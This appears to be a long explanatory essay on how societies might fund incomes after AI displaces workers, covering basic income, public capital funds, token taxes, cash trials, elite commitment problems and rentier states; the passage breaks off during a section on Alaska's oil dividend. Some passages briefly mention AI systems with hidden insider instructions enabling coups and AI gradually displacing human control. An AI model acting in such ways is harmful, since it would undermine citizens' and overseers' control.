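A universal basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, with no test of need or work. Universal basic capital gives everyone a stake in income-earning assets instead. Both can provide the same income. In the worked example, a 50% tax on capital income and a public fund that owned half of all capital would each bring in 80.

A basic income and a share in capital might fail in different ways. A basic income needs a rule to make it grow, and Growiec and colleagues expect capital owners to lobby for one that lets it lag behind their profits. Income from a share in capital grows with capital automatically. Owners would also have less to gain from hiding profits or moving abroad than under a high tax. Some companies might still leave, so Growiec and colleagues mention a proposal to base companies' contributions to the fund on domestic sales.

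People must not be able to sell their stake, or ownership would soon become concentrated again. Russia gave its citizens privatisation vouchers in the 1990s, and many sold them for very little. A ban on sales prevents this, but it also stops someone facing eviction from using an asset that is supposedly theirs.

Basic capital is also risky. In one week of 2026, AI-linked stocks lost more than a trillion dollars in market value, according to Quartz. If people's monthly income had depended on those shares, many would have had reason to panic. A fund could hold many kinds of assets and base payments on its average returns over several years, but it would then be promising a steady payment, much as a state does.

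A state that owns AI companies has a conflict of interest. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, quoted by The Financial Express, worries that such a government would focus on the return on its investment rather than on protecting the public interest. Citizens who live on the dividends might also vote against safety rules that would reduce their income. A tax on profits creates a similar temptation, but it wouldn't give the state a seat on the companies' boards.

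Basic capital looks better in the long run if the fund is broad. If the transition begins abruptly, cash has the advantage that a state can pay it before acquiring any assets.

### Taxing tokens

Irwin and colleagues favour a tax on tokens, the pieces of text that language models read and write and that AI companies bill for. At a 10% rate, a company that billed $1 for tokens would owe the government 10 cents. Cloud companies, which run many of the models, would check the token counts. Irwin and colleagues want separate rates for different families of models because models vary in how many tokens they split the same sentence into.

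Growiec and colleagues rate this tax the least effective of those they examined. They agree it could reduce inequality at first, perhaps by more than a general tax on capital, because ownership of AI is concentrated. But if competition drives down the price of AI services, revenue will fall. If the price of a token drops by 90%, people have to use ten times as many tokens for the tax to raise the same amount.

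Another weakness is that the tax would do little to remove the advantage software has over staff whose wages are taxed, though it could still raise money. To avoid discouraging investment, Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption and exempt services that one business sells to another. A bank that replaced its clerks with AI would therefore pay no tax on the tokens it bought, while a person chatting with a model at home would.

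A tax on hardware would fall on the input that Growiec and colleagues expect to stay scarce. Irwin and colleagues judged a tax on computing operations to be as easy to audit as their own proposal but more likely to hold back innovation. A state could reasonably start by taxing tokens, if tokens are easiest to measure, as long as it did not rely on that tax to fund a lifelong payment.

### Countries that own little AI

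The companies that build the leading AI models are mostly American or Chinese. A country that buys AI from them may lose wages, and the taxes on those wages, while the profits go abroad. Irwin and colleagues add that multinational companies can assign their software to subsidiaries in low-tax countries, beyond the reach of tax authorities where their customers live.

If foreigners own half the capital in the worked example and the country cannot tax their profits, national income is 120 instead of 200. Keeping people without capital at 60 then takes a 25% tax on domestic owners, twice the earlier rate. Keeping them at 60% of the national average takes a 40% tax, less than before, because the average is lower. Growiec and colleagues likewise describe how foreign ownership can make incomes within a country more equal while making the country poorer. People there might still compare themselves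 with people in richer countries, whom they can see online every day.

A token tax, a sales tax or a contribution based on domestic sales looks better in this respect, because the country where people use the AI would collect it. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the governments of countries with leading AI companies might block such measures. A small country that depends on foreign models would have little to bargain with, especially if its hospitals and offices could not function without them.

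### What happened when researchers handed out cash

In one of several trials of unconditional cash payments, OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman of OpenAI helped to fund, gave about 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years. A comparison group of about 2,000 received $50 a month. Mureithi (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, summarises the results for the Basic Income Earth Network, an advocacy group. Recipients worked 1.3 to 1.4 hours a week less than the comparison group. More than half of their extra spending went on essentials such as food, housing and transport. Their physical health did not improve significantly, and some gains in well-being faded after the first year.

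In Finland's 2017–2018 experiment, the state social insurance agency, Kela, paid 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people 560 euros a month, roughly what they would have received in basic unemployment benefit. They did not have to look for work, and they kept the money if they started working. In the second year, they worked about six days more than the comparison group, but the government had also tightened the rules for ordinary benefits by then, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the payments.

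The Finnish recipients were also more satisfied with their lives (7.3 out of 10, against 6.8 in the comparison group) and expressed more trust in other people and in public institutions. Because the amount was about the same as the old benefit, removing the conditions may explain these differences. That would be encouraging for stability, since people who trust institutions have less reason to attack them. But only 31% of recipients and 20% of the comparison group answered the phone survey, and contented people may have been more willing to respond.

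In the German pilot, just over 100 people aged 21 to 40 who lived alone received 1,200 euros a month for three years from 2021. *Basic Income and Labor Supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) found no significant reduction in work. Like the comparison group, recipients went on working about 40 hours a week, and they became more satisfied with their lives.

The trials therefore give little support to the fear that people stop working as soon as they receive a regular payment. We can learn much less from them about a society in which everyone receives one for life. Three years of $1,000 a month comes to $36,000. For a 30-year-old who lives another 45 years, the same monthly payment for life is worth nearly $300,000 today, at an interest rate of 3%. Someone might sensibly leave a career for the larger sum but not for the smaller one. But a secure income might also encourage people to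 start businesses or train for a new occupation, which they would not risk for three years' money.

A small trial also leaves the rest of society unchanged. Giving more money to a thousand people scattered over two states does not change rents, but landlords may raise them if everyone gets more. No participant had to pay higher taxes to fund the trial, and those who wanted a job could look for one in a normal labour market. The money also put participants ahead of their neighbours, which a universal payment cannot do. If many people gave up work at the same time, the norm of working might weaken, leading even more people to stop.

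Recipients in these trials knew that the money would end on a set date, so they had no reason to organise to defend it. People who expected to live on a payment for the rest of their lives would react very differently to a plan to cut it. That is the political reaction that matters most here, and none of these trials could measure it.

### Everyone, or only those in need

A means-tested payment goes only to people whose income is below some limit. A universal payment requires much more tax, but part of the extra tax goes back to the people who paid it. Suppose that 20 of the 100 adults in a village have lost their jobs and need 1,000 euros a month each. Means-tested support costs 20,000 euros a month, so each of the 80 workers pays 250. A universal payment costs 100,000 euros, so each worker pays 1,250 in tax and gets 1,000 back. Under both systems, each worker pays 250 euros on balance and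 each unemployed adult receives 1,000.

The larger tax bill can still do damage, because it gives workers more reason to avoid tax and politicians a budget five times as big to defend. Means testing also in effect taxes earnings, because people lose support as they earn more. If the villagers without jobs lost a euro of support for every euro they earned, a small part-time job would not raise their income. That would be a problem during a transition when many people may find only part-time or occasional work.

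As more people lose their jobs, means testing saves less. With 80 of the 100 villagers out of work, a means-tested payment would cost 80,000 euros, compared with 100,000 for a universal one. The 20 remaining workers could hardly fund either, so the money would have to come from capital.

Avoiding stigma is a strong reason to pay everyone. If all adults receive the same sum, accepting it reveals nothing about a person, and nobody has to explain their failure to an official. Neighbours can still see who has no job, though, so a universal payment would remove only the shame of claiming benefits.

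A payment to everyone might also be easier to keep. In *The Paradox of Redistribution and Strategies of Equality* (1998), the sociologists Walter Korpi and Joakim Palme argued that welfare states which aim benefits only at the poor end up redistributing less, because the middle class has no stake in those benefits and keeps their budgets small. Some later studies found that this relationship had weakened or disappeared. As long as most people still work, many may object to paying healthy adults who do not.

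While displacement is uneven, a state might therefore do best to combine a small universal payment with insurance that replaces part of a lost salary. The universal payment could grow as fewer people have a salary to insure.

### Proposals in 2026

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, also proposes different kinds of support for three levels of unemployment in the United States. At around 5%, the company proposes training grants, incentives for firms to keep staff, and wage insurance, which tops up people's pay if they have to take a worse-paid job. It would also let more people open tax-favoured capital accounts and allow these to hold shares in AI companies. At 10%, it would prioritise more generous unemployment insurance. Anthropic turns to basic income, sovereign wealth funds or shared equity only at unprecedented levels, where it admits to being less certain.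 In an essay of the same name, released at the same time, Amodei suggests paying for long-term income support through taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax.

OpenAI leans more towards ownership. In April, it proposed a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and distribute the proceeds. It also suggested relying more on taxes on capital gains and corporate income, and exploring "taxes related to automated labor" (Fortune, 2026). In May, Altman said he no longer considered fixed cash payments enough by themselves (Knight, 2026, *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*). He mentioned "universal basic compute" as an alternative, which would be a form of basic capital if it meant a lasting claim on hardware. Elon Musk predicts a "universal high income" and an end to poverty.

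These companies have an interest in the debate, because a promise of future payments may make the public more willing to accept their products and costs them nothing until a government collects. Anthropic, however, has said it is willing to help fund the responses it recommends, and has committed $350 million to research and a fellowship programme.

German politicians were more cautious. At a government summit on November 2, a journalist asked Chancellor Friedrich Merz whether AI made a basic income necessary. Merz said he had always been reserved about the idea and saw many drawbacks, but that AI would change work so fundamentally that Germans would have to think about such questions in the coming years (Walsroder Zeitung, *KI frisst Arbeitsplätze*, 2026). His party had officially rejected the idea, though the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, had shown more interest in it in October.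 The head of the Federal Employment Agency expected AI to eliminate about 800,000 jobs over 15 years and perhaps create as many (Mureithi, *AI, the Future of Work*, 2026), an official forecast that hardly justified a basic income. No country has permanently introduced a universal basic income.

In the United States, the argument was over how much of the AI industry the public should own. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a one-time tax of 50% on leading AI companies, payable in shares. The resulting fund would give the public voting rights, board seats and eventually dividends, according to The Statesman's *Explained*. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman told Sanders he supported public ownership but could not accept 50%. He has suggested 5% instead. President Donald Trump said he was exploring ways to give the public a stake.

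Tom's Hardware reports that Sanders's office valued the fund at $7 trillion and expected it to pay every American $1,000 a year. That is a return of about 5%. Participants in the OpenResearch trial received $1,000 a month, and most of them still needed to work. A 5% stake in the same companies would pay about $100 a year. To replace wages, a public fund would have to own much more than a share of the AI companies, or the companies would have to become many times more valuable than they were in 2026.

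## Why those in power would keep paying

Even if a fund were large enough to replace wages, a later government could stop the payments. If machines did the work and their owners paid most of the tax, everyone else would depend on a promise from people who no longer needed them.

Economists call this a commitment problem. A promise is hard to believe when the person who makes it will later gain by breaking it. In business, contracts usually solve the problem, because a court can make a customer pay. A contract with the people who control the state is harder to enforce, because the state runs the courts and the police.

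In June 1381, English peasants rebelling against a poll tax marched on London and killed the Archbishop of Canterbury. The 14-year-old king, Richard II, met them and agreed to end serfdom. Once they had gone home, he took back his promises, claiming he had made them under threat, and had many of the rebels hanged.

### Money or the vote

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) uses the commitment problem to explain why nineteenth-century European elites gave poor people the vote, although they could expect poor voters to tax them. In the paper's model, a rich elite governs a poor majority. In most years the poor cannot organise a revolt, but occasionally they can. A revolt would then succeed and give them control of the economy, though the fighting would destroy part of it.

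In a dangerous year, the elite can hand out money or extend the vote. The money stops when the danger has passed, and the poor know this. The vote lets them tax the rich in quiet years too. Rearranged, the condition for money alone to prevent a revolt is

y + (1 − β(1 − q)) × t(Y − y) ≥ mY / λ

Here y is a poor person's own yearly income, Y is the average income, and t is the highest tax rate the elite can bear before it moves its wealth out of reach. A poor person therefore gains t(Y − y) in a year with transfers. The chance that a revolt is possible in any given year is q, and β is how much people care about next year compared with this one. The share of the economy that survives a revolt is m, and λ is the share of people who are poor. The left side is what a poor person can expect per year under the elite, starting from a year when a revolt is possible. The right side is what they would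 get after a revolt.

Suppose that 80 out of 100 people are poor and earn 50 each, while the other 20 earn 300 each, so the average is 100. The highest possible tax is 40%, which gives each poor person an extra 20. About half the economy (48%) survives a revolt, leaving each of them with 60. With β at 0.95, the result depends on how often a revolt is possible:

| Years in which a revolt is possible | Worth of the elite's transfers plus own income | Enough to prevent a revolt (60)? |
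|---|---|---|
| 6 in 10 | 62.4 | Yes |
| 2 in 10 | 54.8 | No |

In the second case the elite has to offer the vote, which gives each poor person 70 every year. People who can often threaten a revolt are less likely to get the vote, because the elite has to keep paying them anyway. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this is why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, set up a welfare state in the 1880s instead of extending voting rights. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), which gave them a share of that year's economics prize, adds that an elite that could bind itself to a promise would never have to share power.

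British history broadly fits the model. Parliament extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Taxes rose from 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927, although the First World War accounts for some of that. The Gini coefficient for income in England and Wales fell from 0.63 in 1871 to 0.44 in 1901.

The details are less certain. Osborne (2024) argues in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"* that Acemoglu and Robinson misread statements by Earl Grey, the prime minister behind the 1832 reform, when they cited them as evidence that he feared a rebellion. In *Democracy by Mistake*, Treisman (2020) reviewed every transition to democracy between 1800 and 2015 and found that a few rulers chose reform deliberately, as the king of Denmark did in 1848, but most cases were less clear-cut.

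Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) also corrected the theory in their article. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) identifies the corrected part as the proposition about when the elite extends the vote. The example above is incomplete on this point because the elite could delay reform. With a threat in two years out of ten, people who expected to get the vote in the next crisis would accept money in this one. The elite could not delay forever, because people would stop believing that reform was coming.

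### What changes when machines do the work

AI could change several of these quantities at once. Workers who can organise and strike can threaten the elite often, so q is high. If strikes no longer cost the owners much, q falls. Occasional payments then become less trustworthy, and people have more reason to insist on a lasting guarantee.

Displacement also lowers y. If the 80 poor people in the example lost their wages while average income stayed at 100, the highest tax would give them only 40 each, even if they had the vote. A revolt would still give them 60, so displacement alone makes this society less stable.

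Automated policing, by contrast, would reduce the payments needed to prevent a revolt. If it cut a revolt's chance of success to one in ten, rebels with no other income could expect to gain only 6% of average income each, instead of 60%, and less if the state punished them for failing. The elite could then keep the peace by paying people 6% of average income. That society might be stable even with most of its people very poor compared with the owners.

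The order of these changes therefore matters. If people lose the power to strike while a revolt could still succeed, the elite has good reason to offer them a guarantee it cannot easily take back, but it has much less reason to offer anything once the police are automated.

People in democracies already have the vote, and in the 2000 model nobody can take it away. *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001) drops this assumption. Because democracy redistributes income, the rich may gain from a coup, and highly unequal countries are less likely to remain democratic. In the example, democracy costs each rich person 80 a year while the poor earn wages, and 160 once the rich receive all the income. They would then gain twice as much by ending it.

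Some of the power to strike might even pass from workers to the owners. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a world in which a few AI companies supply much of the thinking that other firms and governments rely on. Those companies could have the same effect on a country as a general strike by refusing access to their AI.

### How long anger lasts

*Crisis without Collapse* (Ova, 2026) combines models from several fields to explain why capitalism has survived so many predictions of its end. In one of them, the elite redistributes just enough to prevent a revolt. Rich countries clearly can choose how much to redistribute. Before taxes and transfers, income inequality is about the same in the United States and Finland, with Gini coefficients of 0.505 and 0.512. Afterwards, the coefficient is 0.395 in the United States and 0.273 in Finland.

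In Ova's model, people compare their income with what they are used to, and they gradually get used to a loss. A sudden drop makes revolt worthwhile temporarily, typically for four to nine years if the drop is eight times the smallest one that could provoke a revolt. Then the danger passes, even if nobody has done anything about the loss. Ova calls the welfare state "a commitment technology" because promises made during the dangerous period will last only if institutions hold them in place, such as the vote, social rights in the constitution, or benefits that rise automatically in a downturn.

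A government could also stop paying gradually. Suppose that people get used to 30% of any remaining loss each year, and would revolt only if their income were more than 10 points below what they were used to. A sudden cut of 20 points would leave them willing to revolt for about two years. A cut of 2 points a year for ten years would take away just as much, but the gap between their income and what they were used to would never reach 7 points. Ponticelli and Voth found that unrest increased with the size of budget cuts. A payment that lags a little behind prices each year may therefore be in more danger than one that a government openly proposes to abolish.

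This model leaves out how people compare themselves with each other, and such comparisons could keep them angry for much longer. Ova also takes the speed of adaptation from studies of happiness, but acknowledges that willingness to revolt may not follow the same course.

Whether angry people act also depends on what they know about each other. Ova expects personalised feeds to make revolts rarer, because people scrolling through them cannot tell how many others share their anger, as they could in a crowded square. But the studies Ova cites from Russia and Africa found that social media and mobile phones increased protest, so the overall effect is uncertain.

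Ova also looked at seven countries that had large protests between 2018 and 2024, and asked whether anything, such as a default or an international loan programme, kept the government from spending money to quell the protests. Three governments were constrained in this way, and the regimes fell in two of those countries, Sri Lanka and Bangladesh. None fell in the other four, which included France, where the government answered the yellow-vest protests with about ten billion euros. The sample is small, and Ova set the criteria after the events. The protests in Bangladesh also began over quotas for government jobs, which the government could have changed without spending anything.

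### The case that people lose their leverage

In *AI and the Transition Paradox*, Sterri argues that a basic income, among other things, could replace work as a source of income and meaning. He thinks the harder problem is how to make the transition. In his account, ordinary people won welfare states, shorter hours and the vote through a long struggle. They succeeded because they could stop production, elites feared a revolution, and full employment strengthened their bargaining position. AI would weaken them just when they needed new institutions. The transition paradox is that the more workers AI replaced, the harder those institutions would be to build. Sterri adds that governments did little to tax capital and land even when organised labour was at its strongest.

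The paradox holds only if struggle by people with economic power was necessary for building welfare states, not just common. Many of those who gained, including disabled people and widows, could never have stopped production. They may have benefited from allies who could, since workers also wanted protection against injury and old age. If so, the question is whether people without work could find new allies.

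In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that powerful states and companies invest in people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because people can affect who stays in power. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would lose the first reason. Parents might still want human teachers, for example, but the state would gain nothing by funding schools. Unlike oil, AI would not run out, so the state would never need productive citizens again. A country that taxed its AI companies to pay a basic income might also fall behind one that did not.

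The argument is weakest where it infers that nobody will pay people who bring in no money. The parents in the example can vote for a party that funds schools. Drago and Laine largely accept this, because they consider democracy a likely precondition for escaping the curse. The oil states they use as a comparison range from Norway to Equatorial Guinea, which also suggests that the source of a state's income does not determine how it treats its people. For democracies, the argument therefore depends on whether democracy would survive. In autocracies, Drago and Laine expect concessions won by threatening revolt to be unstable, and surveillance and cheap drones to make the threat much weaker.

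*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest version of the argument. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people control them openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on human work and thought, which limits how badly they can treat people. If AI removes that dependence, open control also weakens, because consumers have less to spend and governments have less reason to listen. Changes in one area speed up changes in another. For example, companies that replace workers grow richer and can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, and then grow richer still.

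All of this could happen without anyone planning it. In Sterri's account and in Drago and Laine's, some group of people gains the power that others lose. Kulveit and colleagues think even the owners might lose influence to AI systems that make more and more of the decisions.

Whether those in power would keep paying depends largely on how far people are treated well because they are needed. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that being needed matters more than voting, and say that its importance is hard to recognise because nobody has seen a society without it. That also means nobody can test the claim directly. If people were replaced gradually, voters would have time to notice and respond. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that noticing would be enough, since companies and countries that refused to replace people might lose out to those that went ahead.

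### Reasons they might pay anyway

Pensioners are the best evidence against all three arguments. Most of them produce nothing for the market, and they cannot strike. Yet pensions are one of the largest items in the budget of nearly every rich democracy, because pensioners vote in large numbers and punish parties that cut their pensions. In 2024, the British government took a winter heating payment away from about ten million pensioners. After a backlash and heavy losses in local elections, it restored the payment to most of them the following year.

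People on transfers could become a much larger voting bloc than pensioners, but a displaced 30-year-old would lack some of the advantages pensioners have. Other voters think pensioners have earned their pensions, have parents who receive one, and expect to receive one themselves. Voting also does little to protect pensions when the government runs out of money. Greek governments cut pensions repeatedly after 2010, when the state could no longer borrow freely and its creditors demanded savings. Above all, pensioners vote in countries that still need workers and soldiers. Their success shows that votes can protect an income as long as democracy lasts, but the need for workers and soldiers may be what keeps democracy in place.

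*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, makes the general point that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Sterri replies that people without jobs may not unite behind a basic income. They may give up on politics or blame immigrants, and others could encourage them to. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models an elite that needs a majority's approval and can pay to change what people want. As AI makes persuasion cheaper, the elite divides the public faster, because a divided public is easier to sway in either direction. With two competing elites, cheaper persuasion can increase or reduce division. The model is theoretical, so it shows a motive for dividing voters but doesn't provide evidence that anyone can do it reliably.

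Courts can protect people who have no leverage. In 2010, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the state must guarantee everyone the means for a dignified existence. In 2019, the court stopped job centres from cutting basic benefits by more than 30% to punish recipients who refused work. Governments obeyed, although the people who benefited were among the least powerful in the country. The rich also need courts, to settle disputes with each other and protect their property from the government. If a citizen's right to payments had the same legal standing as an owner's right to shares, weakening one right would make the other less secure.

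Another reply is that countries spend more on welfare as they get richer. Sterri attributes this view to the psychologist Steven Pinker, who regards schools, health care and social insurance as things people want more of when they can afford them. The pattern is real and includes generous spending on people who can offer nothing in return, such as those with severe disabilities. But as countries grew richer, workers also gained the vote, unions and skills that employers needed. Past growth therefore cannot show what governments would do if a country got richer while its workers lost power.

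Finally, those in power might keep paying even if the recipients had no leverage over them, because giving could become very cheap. If total income grew twentyfold and wages disappeared, a 3% tax on capital income would leave people who had lived on wages as well off as before. Even a fairly selfish elite might pay that to avoid guilt, disorder and the sight of hungry neighbours. Many owners would also have friends and relatives among the recipients.

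Rivalry between countries could make the 3% seem expensive. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect a country's power to depend less on its population and more on how many AI chips it has. The United States spends roughly 3% of GDP on its armed forces, and a government that feared a rival might rather spend the money on chips than give it away. Cheap giving would also protect only people's absolute income, and they would have no way to ask for a larger share or to object if the gifts stopped.

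### If soldiers and officials are machines too

Even a dictator needs people to carry out orders, and they sometimes refuse. In 1905, the captain of the Russian battleship Potemkin ordered a firing squad to shoot sailors who had protested against rotten meat. The squad joined the protesters instead. Tax officials, judges and police officers can also refuse, or work so slowly that an order has no effect.

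*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a ruler with loyal automated forces and offices would no longer depend on such people. Coups could also become more likely, because whoever took control of the military's AI systems, by a cyberattack or with instructions that an insider had hidden in them, would not have to win over any soldiers. The reasons to keep paying would hold up unequally:

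| Reason to keep paying | Machines do most of the work | Machines also replace soldiers and officials |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Fear of revolt | Still there | Very weak |
| Elections and courts | Still there | Only if the machines obey the law and not just their commander |
| Rivalry within the elite | Still there | Only if no group controls all the machines |
| Generosity | Still there, and cheaper | Still there, but recipients cannot enforce it |

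The table includes rivalry because divided elites have sometimes looked for support among ordinary people. One explanation for the spread of voting rights is that one faction hoped to win with the support of new voters, though Acemoglu and Robinson consider this less important than the threat of revolution. Rival owners might also keep elections to settle who governs without fighting each other.

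Even if the laws stayed the same, a court order requiring the government to pay would have an effect only if the systems that ran the treasury and the police followed it when the president told them not to. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives two reasons why democracies tend to last: parties and unions have organized themselves around the system, and citizens have more control over the army than before. Citizens would lose that control if a few people could command an automated army on their own.

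The Academy also notes that all 27 countries that were democracies in 1920 were democracies in 2020. This comparison leaves out the years in between, including the 1930s, when Germany and Austria became dictatorships even though armies were still made up of people.

### Making the promise hold

A constitutional right to a payment helps most while its recipients are a minority. If 40% of voters live on transfers, the other 60% can outvote them on an ordinary law but not on a constitutional change that needs two-thirds of the vote. The protection is weaker when parliament votes on the change, because seats do not always match votes. In 2010, the Hungarian party Fidesz and its small ally won about 53% of the vote but two-thirds of the seats, and a year later they replaced the constitution. A right can also be too vague to help. A court can tell whether the state has paid a fixed share of national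 income, but would find it much harder to decide what a dignified life costs.

Assets that people own individually give them a claim that does not depend on the yearly budget. To seize them, a government would have to take from millions of people, each of whom would see the loss in their own account, and large shareholders might object to the precedent. Even so, Argentina nationalised private pension funds worth nearly $30 billion in 2008, and Hungary pressed nearly all savers to move their private pensions into the state system in 2010 and 2011. Both governments were short of money, and both promised a state pension in return, which made the loss harder to see. A government could also tax the accounts instead of seizing them.

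A public fund is easier to manage than millions of small accounts, but one vote in the legislature may be enough to change what the fund pays, as Alaskans have learned from cuts to their yearly dividend. The fund would be safer if its payout formula were in the constitution and an independent board sent the money directly to citizens. The two approaches could also be combined, with the fund holding the assets and every citizen having a personal share that courts treated as property.

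None of these safeguards would stop a ruler who could use machines to defy the courts. Rules about who can command armed and administrative systems may therefore protect a basic income as much as the law that sets it up.

Another device is to act early. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass an AI tax before they lose the incentive to care about their citizens. Sterri wants reform, and AI designed to make workers more productive, while workers still have some power. Starting early would also give a payment time to gain defenders. Recipients would form associations, shops would rely on their spending, and banks that had lent against the payment would want it to continue. Parties and unions grew up around voting rights in a similar way.

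Workers have the most leverage when they see the least need to use it. Carvalho cites a 2023 Pew survey in which 62% of respondents expected AI to have a major impact on the workforce within twenty years, but only 28% expected it to affect their own job. People who expect to keep their wages may not go on strike for a basic income.

A rule that costs little at first might avoid this problem. Suppose that whenever labour's share of national income fell below 60%, the state had to pay out the difference in equal amounts to everyone. With a labour share of 58%, the payments would come to only 2% of national income, and neither workers nor owners would have much reason to fight over them. At 20%, the payments would come to 40% of national income, and the rule would cost owners the most when workers had the least power to defend it.

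## Places where citizens already live on rents and public payments

In several places, people already receive money or well-paid jobs that depend little on the value of their work. The money comes mostly from oil, and in one case from a casino. Political scientists call a state funded mainly by income from a resource, rather than by taxes on its people's work, a rentier state. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position, so these places offer some evidence of how citizens and rulers might behave.

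### State jobs in the Gulf

The governments of Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Oman own their countries' oil and gas and have taxed their citizens very little. They share the income through cheap fuel and electricity, free health care and, above all, state jobs. Chan and colleagues report that in 2001 most of these governments employed more than 60% of working citizens, and that the Emirates employed 90%.

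These public jobs pay better than private ones, are more secure and demand less. In Arab countries, public employees are also happier and more satisfied with their lives than private employees. The better conditions may explain much of this, but so may the latent functions of work, such as daily structure and social contact.

Many young citizens would rather wait for a state post than take a private job. If a state post pays twice as much, a graduate who gets one after waiting two years without income still earns almost twice as much over 30 years as one who joins a private firm at once. Waiting therefore often makes sense for the graduate, even though it leaves the country with high youth unemployment. A government that created comfortable posts for people displaced by AI might also struggle to fill the jobs that still needed a person.

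When uprisings spread through the Arab world in 2011, Gulf rulers spent heavily. Saudi Arabia announced packages worth about $130 billion, or nearly $7,000 per citizen, which included 500,000 homes and 60,000 jobs in the Interior Ministry. Protests there stayed small, but the police were also out in force, so the money was not the only reason. Kuwait gave each citizen about $3,600 early that year, yet in November protesters angry about corruption stormed the parliament building. In Bahrain, the king promised every family about $2,650 just before the protests began. Many protesters belonged to the Shia majority, which had long complained of discrimination by the Sunni monarchy, and the payment did not address that complaint. The government crushed the uprising after Saudi and Emirati forces arrived.

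The price of oil then fell from over $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to under $30 in early 2016. Saudi Arabia cut public employees' allowances in September 2016 but restored them seven months later, after calls for protest had spread online. It later introduced a sales tax, which it tripled in 2020, and pushed citizens into private jobs. Chan and colleagues note that the high wages citizens had come to expect hindered such efforts to move them into private jobs across the Gulf. They also cite research which found that the authorities often responded with more repression when the public opposed subsidy cuts.

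Foreigners do most of the private-sector work in the Gulf states, and in Qatar and the Emirates they make up nearly nine-tenths of the population. Few of them can ever become citizens, and a worker who goes on strike risks deportation. For citizens, this workforce is somewhat like machines, because it produces much of the country's output and has no vote. Gulf citizens have kept their privileges for decades without being needed in most private firms. However, their rulers still need them as officials, police and soldiers, and there are few enough citizens for oil money to support them generously. Saudi Arabia, which has many more citizens, has had to change its system sooner than Qatar.

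### Does oil keep rulers in power?

According to the theory of the rentier state, a ruler with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support, so people have less reason to demand a say in government. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013), a review of the evidence, found robust support for the claim that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more durable. *Curving the resource curse* (Pinckney, 2020) found that fewer nonviolent resistance campaigns begin in autocracies with more oil and gas revenue.

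The effect may not be limited to oil or to dictatorships. In *Oil, Nontax Revenue, and the Redistributional Foundations of Regime Stability*, Morrison found that higher government revenue from all nontax sources, including foreign aid, was associated with greater stability in both dictatorships and democracies. Dictatorships used the money to spend more on social programmes for the poor, while democracies used it to tax their elites less. Both uses eased conflict over redistribution.

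In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the claim that oil blocks democracy. Oil countries may differ from others in many ways besides oil, and a badly governed country may depend on oil because nobody will invest in anything else there. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed each country over time, with data going back to 1800, and found no sign of a resource curse.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The big oil change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that Haber and Menaldo were right only about the period before the 1970s. Until then, a few foreign companies had kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept better terms, and the money began to reach the state. Between 1940 and 1980, countries that produced at least $100 of oil per person a year became democratic at almost exactly the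 same rate as other countries. After 1980, the other countries became democratic at more than twice the rate of the oil producers, or five times the rate when the threshold was set at $500 per person.

Haber and Menaldo also pointed out that most of 53 resource-dependent states became more democratic over time. Andersen and Ross replied that this is like testing a drug without a control group, since countries without oil had made much more progress toward democracy.

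Researchers still disagree about whether oil makes democracy less likely. Lall's reanalysis, which handled missing data differently, supported Andersen and Ross, but another found that their result for the years after 1980 was not robust. Wright, Frantz and Geddes (2013), in *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival*, found that oil protects autocrats from being overthrown by rival autocrats but does not make democracy less likely. Smith and Waldner (2021), in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics*, argue that even the effect on autocrats' survival disappears after correcting for which territories became independent states. Kuwait and Qatar, for example, might have become provinces of a larger neighbour without British protection. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, they also point to Indonesia and Mexico, major oil producers where long dictatorships gave way to democracy at the end of the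 last century.

*Declining Oil Production* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) studied 36 countries whose oil production had fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 had become more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to other countries and their own earlier trend, and by about 20 points among the larger producers. This is what one would expect if rulers who lose their oil money have to bargain with their people again. But falling production can also cause an economic crisis, which may bring down a government whether or not it had been buying support with oil money.

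If that is the mechanism, rulers with a lasting income from AI might never have to bargain in this way. But the dispute is mainly about why some dictatorships do not become democracies. It offers much less evidence on whether an established democracy would collapse if its revenue came from AI, and Morrison's results suggest such revenue might even make it more stable. The history of oil also suggests that it matters whether profits go to companies or the government. A public stake in AI companies could help citizens in a democracy but strengthen the ruler in a dictatorship.

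### Alaska's dividend

Alaska earned about $900 million from oil leases in the early years of its North Slope boom, and legislators quickly spent it. Voters then set up the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil royalties. The fund has paid a yearly dividend to nearly every resident, including children, since 1982. The dividend has ranged from $331 in 1984 to more than $2,000 in some later years.

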